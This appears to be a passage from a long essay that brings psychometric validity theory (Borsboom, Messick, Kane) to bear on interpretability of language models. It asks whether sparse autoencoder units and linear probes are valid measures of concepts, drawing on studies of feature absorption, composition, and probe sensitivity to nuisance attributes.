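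Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, describes one of their examples, a task in which a child sees weights on both sides of a balance and says whether it will tip. Psychologists have theories about the strategies that children use at different stages. A child who only counts the weights will expect the balance to stay level if each side has two, and will be wrong if they hang at different distances from the middle. The same child will expect three weights at distance 2 to outweigh one weight at distance 4, and will be right, because 3 × 2 is more than 1 × 4. A more advanced child, who knows that distance matters but not how to combine it with weight, may have to guess on this problem.

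Each strategy therefore predicts its own pattern of right and wrong answers. In 1997 Jansen and van der Maas examined how well children's answers match these patterns, using a model that sorts children into types. The attribute is the strategy, and the theory explains how it produces each answer. A total score would hide which strategy a child uses, because a child with a more advanced strategy can do worse on some questions.

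Many tests have no such theory behind them. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, the questionnaire that Cronbach and Meehl admired, was designed to predict psychiatric diagnoses as well as possible. Borsboom thinks designing a test this way is very unlikely to produce a valid measurement. In the best set of questions for prediction, each question adds something new, so the questions tend to be uncorrelated, whereas questions with a common cause correlate.

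Borsboom suggests that test makers should build validity into a test instead of looking for it afterwards. He says that nobody in the natural sciences builds an instrument without some idea of how it works, and that validity has never been a major topic there. The thermometer fits this only in part, since its makers knew that heat expands mercury but did not yet know what heat is.

### Messick, Kane and the uses of scores

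Messick defined validity as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions people base on test scores. So validity is a property of interpretations and uses of scores, not of tests, and it comes in degrees. Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as part of validity.

Michael Kane kept the focus on interpretations and uses but made the research more manageable. In his argument-based approach, a tester writes out the steps that lead from the scores to a conclusion or decision, then checks them and the plausible alternatives. Hathcoat gives the example of 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. If a teacher uses them to see what students have learned, comparing the questions with the course aims may be enough. A university that uses them to place students in academic programmes needs much stronger evidence.

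Messick and Kane's followers argue that a test does not purport to measure anything, since only people can do that. They add that the same scores may support one conclusion well and another poorly. Borsboom grants most of this, but he thinks that "valid", used this way, means no more than "true" or "well supported".

He illustrates this with a joke test that has one instruction: write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute, and reports that they don't correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. This interpretation is well supported, so it is valid on Messick's view, although the test is plainly invalid. Messick could reply that he meant only interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute". But such an interpretation is correct only if the test does measure the attribute, and whether it does is Borsboom's original question.

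The goals that Messick combined can also conflict. Suppose a medical school uses an IQ test to select students from two ethnic groups. If the test is unbiased and the groups differ in how widely intelligence varies, the same score will generally predict different performance in each group. To admit the best future doctors, the school might need a cut-off of 115 for one group and 120 for the other. Many people would consider that unfair, but a single cut-off would make selection less accurate. A test whose scores predicted equally in both groups would have to be biased. So there is no total validity to maximize. This is a good objection to Messick but a weaker one to Kane, who evaluates each use separately.

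Borsboom (2009), reviewing the handbook *Educational Measurement*, complains that Kane never defines validity. Borsboom gives the example of multiplying a person's birth year by their height and dividing by the square root of the number in their postal code. The result might be useful for something, and somebody could construct an argument for using it, but it would not measure anything. He thinks researchers without a definition of validity will find validation endless because they don't know what they are trying to find out.

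Critics think Borsboom leaves out the questions that matter most when tests affect people's lives. His theory doesn't address whether a college should use the SAT for admissions, and a test that is valid by his definition could do a great deal of harm. Kane, quoted in Zhao's *Measuring the Nonexistent* (2023), wrote that in many testing situations "talk of Truth seems hollow". Shepard (2016) objects that simplicity does not guarantee wise scientific inquiry.

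Zhao also discusses an older example from Shepard, in which students who want to go to medical school might take science classes instead of humanities to raise their admission test scores. The test might then become worse at identifying who will succeed, even though its questions haven't changed. Zhao argues that a realist has to say either that the test's validity changed or that people were wrong to consider it valid. Borsboom could say that only its usefulness changed. That seems right, but it makes validity harder to establish, because nearly all the evidence from outside a test is evidence of usefulness.

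### Could anyone know, and would any test pass?

Hathcoat objects that Borsboom gives few details of how to establish the causal claim. A reflective model's good fit does not prove that the attribute causes the scores. The children's balance task is an unusually favourable case because a researcher can state each strategy as a rule. Nobody has a comparable account of how extraversion makes people tick "agree" on a questionnaire.

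Borsboom replies that a definition does not need to include a test for whether it applies. Philosophers can define truth as correspondence to the facts, for example, without giving a method for discovering all the facts. In his 2009 review, he says it is easy to define validity, harder to say which tests are plausibly valid, and hard to impossible to specify what evidence would prove validity in general. This defends the definition, but it gives researchers little new help with many attributes.

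A different objection is that "exists" needs explaining. Borsboom discusses a study that rates the aggression of Donald Duck, Mickey Mouse and Woody Woodpecker by counting aggressive acts in five randomly chosen minutes of film. Although the characters are invented, he argues that the study presupposes that they differ in aggression over all their films, and that these differences lead to differences in the sample. So an attribute can be a social construction and still exist in the sense he needs.

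This makes it easy for an attribute to count as existing. A character's aggression over all the films is a total or an average, but Borsboom argued for realism on the grounds that a sum of answers cannot cause the answers. If the average over all the films can lead to the count in five minutes of film, he needs to explain why a person's average over a thousand similar questions cannot lead to their score on twenty.

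Zhao would drop the requirement that the attribute exist. Scientists often measure constructs whose reality they doubt, and they assess their instruments without settling the matter. Zhao proposes to start from the practice of validation and to posit a real attribute only where this is scientifically useful. Zhao also warns against a common way of arguing that an attribute is real. Spearman and the defenders of the Big Five argued that their factors must be real because they predict so much. But on Borsboom's definition, a claim of validity already includes the claim that the attribute exists, so validity cannot be independent evidence for it.

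The definition may also make most psychological tests invalid, or hardly any, depending on how one reads the causal condition. On a strict reading, which Larroulet Philippi considers, all differences in the attribute, and nothing else, must cause differences in the scores. Even the best intelligence test fails this condition, because it has too few questions to detect small differences and because motivation and mood affect the results. Any medical test that misses some cases of a disease fails too. On a loose reading, some differences in the attribute need only cause some differences in the scores. Borsboom and colleagues probably meant this reading, and few tests of real attributes would fail it, but it also implies that a weighing scale measures height.

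Larroulet Philippi argues that no reading in between works unless it refers to the purpose of the measurement. Suppose one weighing scale always reads two kilograms too high, and another is right on average but varies by one kilogram between uses. The first is better for tracking a diet, and the second for checking whether a boxer is under a weight limit. Borsboom makes a very similar comparison between the WAIS and the Stanford-Binet, but he concludes that validity has no degrees and that quality is a separate matter, while Larroulet Philippi concludes that validity depends on what people want to know. If a causal link alone is not enough for validity, as the case of height suggests, then the definition needs some standard of quality, and Larroulet Philippi has the stronger argument.

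Requiring the attribute to exist could still make many tests invalid. If critical thinking is not a real attribute, no test of it is valid, even one that predicts success at university. On Borsboom's view, a university could keep using such a test but should not call it a measurement.

### Are the two views compatible?

Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that tests can be valid in Borsboom's sense only if some version of scientific realism is true. An anti-realist, who denies that psychological attributes exist or that claims about them can be justified, can still accept Borsboom's definition, but Hathcoat notes that they would then have to refuse to call any test valid.

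Hood thinks that Borsboom's and Messick's views may be complementary, each supplying part of what a realist needs, although Borsboom and colleagues presented theirs as an alternative to Messick's. Borsboom explains what a claim of validity means and what must exist for it to be true, while Messick provides tools for justifying such claims. Messick also had realist sympathies. He wrote in 1998 that constructs are fallible attempts to capture traits that exist independently of them, though he added that some useful constructs correspond to nothing real.

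That addition limits the reconciliation. If a construct corresponds to nothing, Messick can still ask how well the evidence supports a use of the scores, but Borsboom can only say that the test is invalid. When a construct refers to something, the views are largely compatible, and a follower of Kane could take "differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores" as the interpretation to defend. The two sides would still disagree about whether social consequences are part of validity.

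Realism may not be necessary. Peterson's *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences* reports that Hood later argued that a researcher who chooses a reflective model need not believe in the construct. Larroulet Philippi adds that some anti-realists accept causal explanations, so they might also be able to accept a causal account of validity.

Caroline Stone defends construct validity without adopting either view. As Larroulet Philippi quotes her, a measure has construct validity if and only if "we are sufficiently justified in believing" that it tracks the construct. Unlike Messick, she leaves out the uses of scores. But like him, she makes validity depend on justification, so a test that nobody has studied cannot be valid. In Borsboom's terms, she has defined successful validation. Her definition uses "tracks" where his uses causation, and Larroulet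 Philippi points out that she doesn't explain the word.

Borsboom's first condition, that the attribute exists, covers much of what Stone calls construct legitimacy, but it can only be met or not met, whereas psychologists often revise a construct. Stone (2021), in *Psychological Construct Validity*, counts a revision as progress if it coheres with the goals of the research field, and she uses a theory of explanatory coherence to prevent researchers from justifying any revision they like. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* similarly separates the evaluation of theories from the validation of tests. Such an account is useful while research is under way, but a realist would add that a revision can fit the field's goals and still describe nothing that exists.

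### Composites are not measurements

Borsboom's definition excludes formative models. A weighted sum such as socioeconomic status does not cause its components, so he proposes calling it an index instead of a measurement. A question such as "What is your annual income?" can still be valid or invalid as a measure of income, but what to include in the index is a matter of convention and usefulness. He does not see this exclusion as a weakness of his theory, because asking whether the sum is a "valid" measure of status seemed contrived to him.

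He suggests in his review of *Educational Measurement* that many educational test scores are composites of this kind. A mathematics examination may combine several distinct skills that a curriculum happens to group together. Testers who require such a total to be internally consistent may drop skills the curriculum was meant to teach. They also won't be able to say which single attribute the total measures, because there isn't one.

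His argument does not apply to every sum. If differences in one ability cause differences in the answers to twenty questions, they also cause differences in the total, and the total is a valid measure of that ability. Composites fail because no attribute is a common cause of their components. But differences in each component still cause differences in the total. On the loose reading of the two conditions, a decathlon score would therefore be a valid measure of sprinting speed, though few people would use it for that.

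The definition also does not prevent anyone from measuring socioeconomic status in another way. If status is a real standing in society, the social-ladder question that Edwards suggested could be a valid test of it, although the weighted sum is not.

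## Whether a network feature is a cause or a composite of activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two equations. The first computes each unit's score as a weighted sum of activations, which Borsboom would call an index, and this seems to make every network feature a composite. The second reconstructs the activations from the scores and has the form of a reflective model.

### One unit, two equations

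Write x for an activation and x_j for one of its coordinates, of which GPT-2 small has 768. In the usual design, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the encoder computes the score of unit i as

z_i = σ(Σ_j w_ij x_j + b_i)

The weights w_ij and the constant b_i are fixed after training. The function σ (sigma) sets low values to zero, for example by replacing every negative number with zero or by keeping only the largest few scores. Apart from σ and the constant, this is the equation of a composite, and the score has no error term, like a decathlon total.

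The decoder runs the other way:

x = Σ_i z_i a_i + e

Here a_i is the direction of unit i, and e is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. There is also a constant, which is the same for every activation. For a single coordinate, the equation is x_j = a_1j z_1 + a_2j z_2 + … + e_j. This is the reflective equation with many constructs instead of one. The coordinates are the indicators, the entries of the directions are the loadings, and the scores z_i take the place of ξ.

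So if one takes each equation literally, the tennis unit in GPT-2 is a composite in the encoder and a common cause in the decoder. Researchers differ on whether to take the decoder equation literally. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain in *Projecting Assumptions* that sparse coding, the older method that SAEs approximate, assumes a linear generative model, in which the data really arose as a sum of a few components. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wrote that sparsity makes it possible to tell which combination of features "produced" an activation. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, use practically the same sum but make no assumption about what generated the activations.

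If we treat the decoder as an account of causes, we have to distinguish how strongly the feature was actually present when the activation arose from the value the encoder computes, even though both are written z. Psychologists make the same distinction between the latent variable ξ and a factor score.

A feature that causes activations can differ from a score computed from them, even in a simple case. Suppose two features are each on or off, independently of each other, and an activation is the sum of the directions that are on plus random noise. If the directions overlap, the odds that the first feature is on also depend on how far the activation extends along the second direction, because the second feature could have produced part of the activation along the first. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proves that a one-layer encoder, which computes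 one weighted sum per unit, cannot always give the right probability that a feature is on. On the reflective reading, the score is therefore at best an estimate of the feature.

### What a small error shows

People who train SAEs check how closely the decoder rebuilds the activations. A small error doesn't show that the units are what the activations are made of, because it is easy to get one with units that nobody would call concepts. For example, an SAE with 1,536 units can rebuild GPT-2 small's activations with zero error by using two units for each coordinate, one to copy its positive values and the other its negative values. Only the limit on the number of active units rules this solution out.

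Principal components also reconstruct their data. The four components of the four personality scales reproduce every person's scores exactly, but this doesn't show that personality consists of four traits that cause the answers.

An SAE's error term is also less informative than a factor model's, because a factor model requires the errors of different indicators to be uncorrelated. SAE training only makes the errors small, and the errors of two coordinates may still be strongly correlated. A well-trained SAE is therefore weaker evidence of common causes than a passed tetrad test.

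A probe has no decoder. It resembles a formative model with a single outcome, and the meaning of its score depends on the researcher's labels, just as the meaning of "socioeconomic status" depended on the sociologist's choice of outcome. If the labels for tennis correlate with labels for something else, the weights may follow either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives refusal as an example. If a probe predicts from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can decode refusal from that layer, but they cannot yet conclude that the model represents refusal there.

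| | Score | Rebuilds the activation? | What fixes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Weighted sum | No | The researcher's labels |
| Principal component | Weighted sum | Exactly, with all components | The largest possible variance |
| SAE unit | Weighted sum, with low values set to zero | Approximately | A small error with few active units |

### Two features or one

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, and an SAE has three units with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first unit is active for blue things, the second for squares and the third for blue squares. The activation (1, 1) has two exact descriptions:

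- "blue" and "square": 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1, 1), with scores that add up to 2
- "blue square": 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1), with a single score of 1.41

The error is zero in both cases, so it does not show whether there are two features or one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves in general that different encoders can share a decoder but activate different units.

The sparsity penalty does favour one of them, the single "blue square" unit. In many SAEs the penalty is proportional to the sum of the scores, and one score along the diagonal of a square is smaller than the sum of two scores along its sides. Training minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.2, the best scores for "blue" and "square" are 0.9 each, because lowering them from 1 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the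 error. The total loss is 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.38. The best score for "blue square" is 1.31, with a loss of 0.01 + 0.26 = 0.27. An SAE that penalizes the number of active units instead would also favour the single unit.

None of this depends on what caused the activation. If the network had computed the colour and the shape separately, the activation would still be (1, 1) and the penalty would still be lower with one unit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that the same thing happens when activations are spread evenly in all directions. Adding a direction lowers the loss even if the SAE already has enough to rebuild every activation.

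In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which the causes were known. They generated each input from two of four features, one from a pair modelled on colours and one from a pair modelled on shapes. They trained a small network to compress the inputs into two numbers, and then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on those numbers. When the two features in an input always had the same strength, the SAEs mostly learned combinations like "blue square", and only one SAE out of five found even one of the original features.

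A commenter replied that this was a success, because every input contained a pair and so the SAE's training data held no information about the four features the researchers had in mind. Anders agreed that in this version the real features of the data were not the ones they had intended. Whether the SAE succeeded depends on what counts as a "true" feature. The pairs described the data better, but the researchers had still produced every input by choosing a colour and a shape, so "blue" was a cause and "blue square" was a summary.

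In another version, three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. More of the SAEs then found the original four features, but some still learned combinations. No method can separate two features that always occur together. Peng and colleagues accept this, even though their atomic theory implies that there is one best set of features.

### Does "Einstein" consist of other features?

Leask and colleagues looked for the same problem in real language models. They tested whether SAE units are canonical, meaning unique, complete and indivisible. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 units each, and two on Gemma 2 2B.

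Moving units from a larger SAE into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. Some units lowered the smaller SAE's error, so they must have contributed something new. One was active on the phrase "make sure", for which the SAE with 768 units had nothing similar. Other units raised the error because they repeated what the smaller SAE already contained, and these had to replace old units rather than be added alongside them. As size increased across the eight SAEs, the average squared error fell steadily from 2.72 to 1.14, with roughly 35 to 44 units active at a time, and it did not level off at a size where all the features had been found.

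To test whether units can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the directions of the units in the first. The first SAE had 49,152 units and the meta-SAE had 2,304, of which about four were active for each direction. The unit for Albert Einstein split into scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The unit for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. They also gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original unit from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

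The parts resembled the units of smaller SAEs trained directly on the activations. This supports the idea that larger SAEs combine into single units what smaller ones keep separate, as with the blue square. For three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six units with two active at a time, while a larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time.

The evidence that "Einstein" is just a mixture is weaker than the evidence that its direction can be split. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include what is specific to Einstein. "Scientist", "famous" and "German" would fit Max Planck just as well. Einstein's direction could also be close to the direction for scientists because Einstein was a scientist, in which case the split reflects a relation between two concepts. The meta-SAE has its own limit on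 the number of active units, so its parts are no more certain to be basic than the units it divides. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the basic units, and they advise researchers to choose the size of an SAE to suit the task.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, offer a sharper criterion for features with more than one dimension. Such a feature is reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. For example, "blue square" is reducible if whether something in the texts is blue is independent of whether it is square. The days of the week are an irreducible feature. Language models arrange them in a circle, where the horizontal position largely determines the vertical one, so neither coordinate is a feature by itself.

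Whether something meets the criterion depends on the collection of inputs. If every square in the collection were blue, colour and shape would not vary independently, and the pair would count as one feature. Whether socioeconomic status counts as one variable similarly depends on the country.

### A unit for sport that is silent on tennis

Sparsity can also distort a unit that people have labelled correctly. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation is 1 for texts about any sport, and the second is 1 for texts about tennis. Football texts have the activation (1, 0) and tennis texts have (1, 1). An SAE with a sport unit, (1, 0), and a tennis unit, (0, 1), rebuilds both, but its scores on tennis texts add up to 2. If the tennis unit has the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, it rebuilds tennis texts by itself with a score of 1.41. The sport unit is then active on football texts and inactive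 on tennis texts.

Researchers call this absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a proof that, in a simple model of this kind, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. An SAE's reconstruction error therefore doesn't reveal absorption. The review also reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 on one measure, with higher rates in larger and sparser SAEs. That measure compares units with probes, so it depends on the probes capturing the right concept.

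Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that the units must meet when the loss is at its minimum. One is that no unit is active only when some other unit is active. A tennis unit would break this rule if another unit were active on all sports. Dorrell uses such conditions to explain why a unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits in a larger SAE into separate units for digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters. Dorrell thinks this split is probably not a sign that the network lacks a general concept of base64, because the training objective would split the concept even if the network had it.

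The units an SAE learns also depend on the design of its encoder. With the simplest choice of σ, each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. Hindupur and colleagues showed that such a unit will miss a concept that no flat boundary separates from the others. An SAE that always keeps the same number of scores has trouble when some concepts take up more dimensions than others. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values still learn partly different units. The units therefore depend partly on how the SAE was built and trained, much as the weights in an index depend on the people who built it.

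### What "cause" could mean in the decoder

Unit 4588 stands for a pattern in the activation's 768 coordinates, not a separate cause of them. This conflicts with the most literal causal reading of the decoder, in which the features cause the coordinates. Similarly, the notes C, E and G make up a C major chord, and the chord doesn't cause the C to sound. Philosophers call this relation constitution. A cause and its effect are two different things, whereas a change in the notes changes the chord without any further event in between.

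Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017) argue in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* that if a psychological factor is only the variance that a set of indicators share, it cannot cause that variance, because nothing causes itself. The arrows in the model's diagram then mean "is part of" rather than "causes". The equations are the same either way, so correlations between the indicators cannot be used to determine which meaning is right. They recommend the causal interpretation when researchers want to measure a construct and have reason to expect a common cause, and the part-whole interpretation when researchers only want to compress data.

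Neuroscientists face the same choice between reflective and formative models. Kievit, Romeijn and colleagues (2011), in *Mind the gap*, translated two philosophical theories into measurement models. If a psychological attribute is identical with a brain property, psychological tests and brain scans are both reflective indicators of it. If the attribute merely depends on the brain's state, so that it cannot differ unless that state does, the model is formative. An SAE score depends on the activation in this second way, because it cannot change unless the activation does, and many different activations give the same score.

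If a feature is a pattern in the activation, the reflective model fails and the unit is a composite. The reflective model can still hold if the cause lies elsewhere, for example in the input. A headline's topic, such as tennis, helps determine which numbers appear in the network, just as a pianist's decision to play C major causes the three notes. On this reading, the property of the text is the construct, the coordinates are its indicators, and the score is an estimate of it.

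On this reading, the error consists of other properties of the text that the few active units leave out. Unlike the error in a pupil's test score, it doesn't include anything like luck or mood, because a network that receives the same text twice computes the same activation, apart from rounding.

The reading can also be wrong about a particular unit. If being about tennis raises the coordinates in proportion to the unit's direction, then changing only the topic should move them in the same proportion. Suppose the direction is (0.71, 0.71), but turning a tennis headline into a chess headline lowers the coordinates by 1 and 0.2. The direction would then be wrong as a set of loadings, even if the score separates tennis from chess perfectly. In practice, an editor can't change only the topic, because the players and the tournament change too.

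The common cause could also be a pattern in an earlier layer. For example, a pattern in layer 5 helps produce the activation in layer 8, so it can be a common cause of the coordinates there. The model would still be reflective, and unlike a property of the text, the cause would be inside the network. But the decoder of an SAE trained on layer 8 doesn't describe layer 5, so a researcher would have to identify the earlier pattern, change it, and check whether the layer 8 coordinates move along the unit's direction.

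Experiments that change a feature and watch the output test how the feature affects later layers. If a researcher adds the tennis direction to an activation and the network then writes about Wimbledon, the pattern in that layer has affected later ones, which is good evidence that it matters. This is not evidence that the pattern caused the activation it belongs to, because adding the direction changes that activation's coordinates by definition. Just as a chord can startle someone, a composite of activations can also have effects.

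### Across inputs and on one input

SAEs learn from differences between inputs. Leask and colleagues trained each of their GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens. Differences in a property may explain differences in activations across all those tokens without the property being a step in how the network processes any one of them. Similarly, general intelligence was not one of the steps Einstein took to continue the number series. GPT-2 computes an activation by multiplying and adding numbers layer by layer, not by adding up the units of an SAE.

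Philosophers disagree about whether a latent variable that causes differences between people must also be a cause within each person. Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015 that it must, if it is a cause at all. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, defended the view that it need not be.

This is easier to investigate in networks than in people, because a researcher can run the same text through a network twice, removing one unit's contribution the second time and keeping everything else the same.

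Joshi and colleagues distinguish the average effect of such a change over many prompts from its effect on a particular prompt. If removing a unit makes refusal more likely on half of the prompts and less likely on the other half, the average effect can be zero even though the unit affects refusal on every prompt. The average effect also doesn't show what would have stopped a model from complying with a particular harmful request.

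In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each unit from Gemma 2 2B in different contexts where it was active and recorded how the scores for the possible next tokens changed. Removing a unit with one fixed effect would push these scores in the same direction every time, by a larger or smaller amount. Few units behaved this way. Among 10,632 units involved in recalling which country a city is in, the effects were often structured but usually spread over several directions. For units involved in operations such as copying an earlier word, the effects were mostly scattered.

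These results count against using a unit's average effect, or its label, to explain what the network did with one particular text. They don't show that the units are unreal or do nothing. A unit that helps to copy a word should promote "apple" in one text and "river" in another, and it could be doing the same job both times.

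## Judging features by their relations to other measures

Cronbach and Meehl could study a feature through its network of laws, without first settling whether it is a cause or a composite. For unit 4588 in GPT-2 small, the supposed tennis unit, the network could include these laws:

- The unit is active on a Wimbledon match report and on an explanation of the tie-break, and inactive on football reports and recipes.
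- Its scores agree with other ways of measuring whether a text is about tennis, such as people's labels or a count of tennis words.
- Among texts that are equally about tennis, its scores do not depend on things that often go with tennis, such as a Serbian name or a report of a victory.
- Whenever it is active, a unit for sport in general is active too.

An SAE with absorption breaks the last law, because its sport unit does not activate on tennis texts. People who publish a probe usually check only part of the second law, by testing whether the score predicts labels on new texts.

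### Two scores with the same accuracy

Klein explains why this check is too weak. Suppose a researcher wants a score for whether a restaurant review praises the service. Let T be 1 if it does and 0 if it criticizes the service, and let N be the same for the food. Service is the target, and food is what Klein calls a nuisance, an attribute distinct from the target that may be correlated with it. Now compare a pure score, s = T, with a mixed one, s = T + αN, where α is 0.6:

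| Review | T | N | s = T | s = T + 0.6N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticizes it, so both have an AUC of 1. The same is true for any α between 0 and 1, because reviews that praise the service score at least 1 and reviews that criticize it score at most α. But if a reviewer changes their mind only about the food, the first score doesn't change and the second changes by 0.6.

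Real probes make mistakes, so a score that mixes service and food can be a more accurate measure of opinions of service than a score meant to capture service alone. If opinions of service and food agree in 90% of reviews, a reviewer's opinion of the food is a good clue to their opinion of the service.

### Changing only the nuisance

Klein measured how much this matters in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each of four pairs of target and nuisance, Klein compared 70 ordinary probes, which differed in the layer they read and how their weights were chosen. The probes were trained on texts in which target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time. This is close to the natural rate for one of the pairs, in which the target is whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse and the nuisance is the person's gender. In the original biographies, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91%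 of the nurses are women.

Klein then used versions of the test texts in which only the nuisance had changed. Crowd workers had already rewritten the restaurant reviews for an earlier dataset. A language model edited the other texts, for example by swapping a biography's pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. Klein kept only the edits that two language models both accepted. A probe's sensitivity is the average change in its score after such an edit, divided by the average gap in score between the two classes of the target. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target does.

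The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best one's:

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Words like "not" and "never" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | Words like "I" and "we" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

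With Qwen, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score at least halfway to the other class. For the biographies, 65 probes were equally accurate, but the most sensitive was more than four times as sensitive to gender as the least. Accuracy did not reliably predict sensitivity, and the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings.

Convergent evidence didn't separate the good probes from the bad ones either. On the restaurant reviews, rewriting the opinion of the service moved every probe with near-best accuracy by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, as it should. Rewriting the opinion of the food moved the same probes by anywhere from −0.10 to 0.89. Campbell and Fiske wanted discriminant evidence for situations like this.

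The contamination seems to come from whatever correlates with the target in the training sample, whether or not the two are correlated in ordinary reviews. In the product reviews, words like "not" occur in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones, whereas "I" and "we" are about equally common in both. Yet after training on samples in which each nuisance was equally correlated with sentiment, the typical probe was more sensitive to "I" and "we" (0.12–0.17) than to "not" (0.05–0.06). When Klein trained on samples without the correlation, the average shift nearly vanished for the biographies and product reviews. For the restaurant reviews with Qwen, it shrank but was still as high as 0.28.

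One remedy that takes fairly little work is to choose the probe that does best on texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticize the food. Klein did this with candidates that included probes trained after removing the directions along which the nuisance varies within each class. With Qwen, this lowered the average sensitivity on restaurant reviews from 0.69 to 0.34, while reducing AUC by 0.007, and on biographies from 0.22 to 0.03. The method needs labels for the nuisance but no edited texts.

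The exact figures for the restaurant reviews are the least certain, because the judges accepted only 86 of the 210 edits. The sensitivities were higher with all 210 included. The edits to "not" are also imperfect. Two other language models flagged 12% to 22% of the accepted ones as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as breaking the text.

This kind of test doesn't work for some pairs of concepts. Klein also tried to change which group an online comment mentions without changing how toxic it is. The judges rejected most of the edited comments, because a claim that a baker discriminated against a gay couple becomes a different claim if the couple is straight. Toxicity and the group mentioned may be distinct attributes, but it isn't always possible to edit one without changing the other.

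### Units from sparse autoencoders

Klein tested only linear probes, which are trained on labels. SAE units might be less prone to this problem, since they aren't trained on labels that happen to be correlated.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, checked both kinds of feature on several concepts at once. They generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and could set how strongly two of these concepts were correlated. They trained several SAE designs on activations from two small language models and looked for the unit that best matched each concept. Probes were clearly better than SAE units until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9.

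Most SAE units tracked only one of the four concepts, which is good discriminant evidence. But each concept was spread over many units, and a classifier generally kept improving until it used about ten of them. A researcher who picks the best single unit and calls it "the past-tense feature" is therefore measuring only part of the concept, just as a vocabulary test measures only part of intelligence. Mueller and colleagues also found that changing one concept's best unit often altered other concepts in the model's behaviour, so a unit's correlations with concepts do not show how selectively it acts.

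Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, ran a test close to Klein's on images. They trained SAEs on two image models and matched up to three units to each attribute that people had marked on photographs of birds, such as a striped belly. They then used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird while keeping its pose and background, and checked whether the matched units switched on or off as they should.

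For one common SAE design, the match to the annotations improved with size up to 2,048 units, but the response to the edited images peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. A unit can match "striped belly" by responding to something else that the striped birds in the photographs share, and such a unit does not respond when only the belly changes. In a second set of images, where the generator removed whole objects from ordinary scenes, SAEs that matched the labels better did not respond better to the edits.

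### Warmth and empathy

These studies looked at a few concepts each, with known rivals. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) built 1,036 directions, which allows a much larger network. For each concept, two language models wrote pairs of stories with the same setup, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite, such as warmth and coldness. The concept's direction is the average activation on the 1,000 stories that express it minus the average on the 1,000 that express its opposite.

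They compared directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the model Qwen3-8B, the directions closest to warmth included those for empathy (0.943), emotional availability (0.887) and care (0.850). The median over all the other concepts was 0.163.

The directions for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943, so they could be a single direction estimated twice with some error. To test this, Scherbakov and colleagues split each concept's stories into two halves and computed a direction from each half. For a typical concept, the two estimates had a cosine of about 0.994. The sine, which measures how far apart two directions are, is 0.33 for warmth and empathy and 0.11 for two estimates of the same concept, so the difference between the concepts is about three times the difference between repeated estimates. They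 repeated the comparison for every concept in three models, correcting for the number of stories, and the distance to the nearest neighbour was always more than 2.4 times the error.

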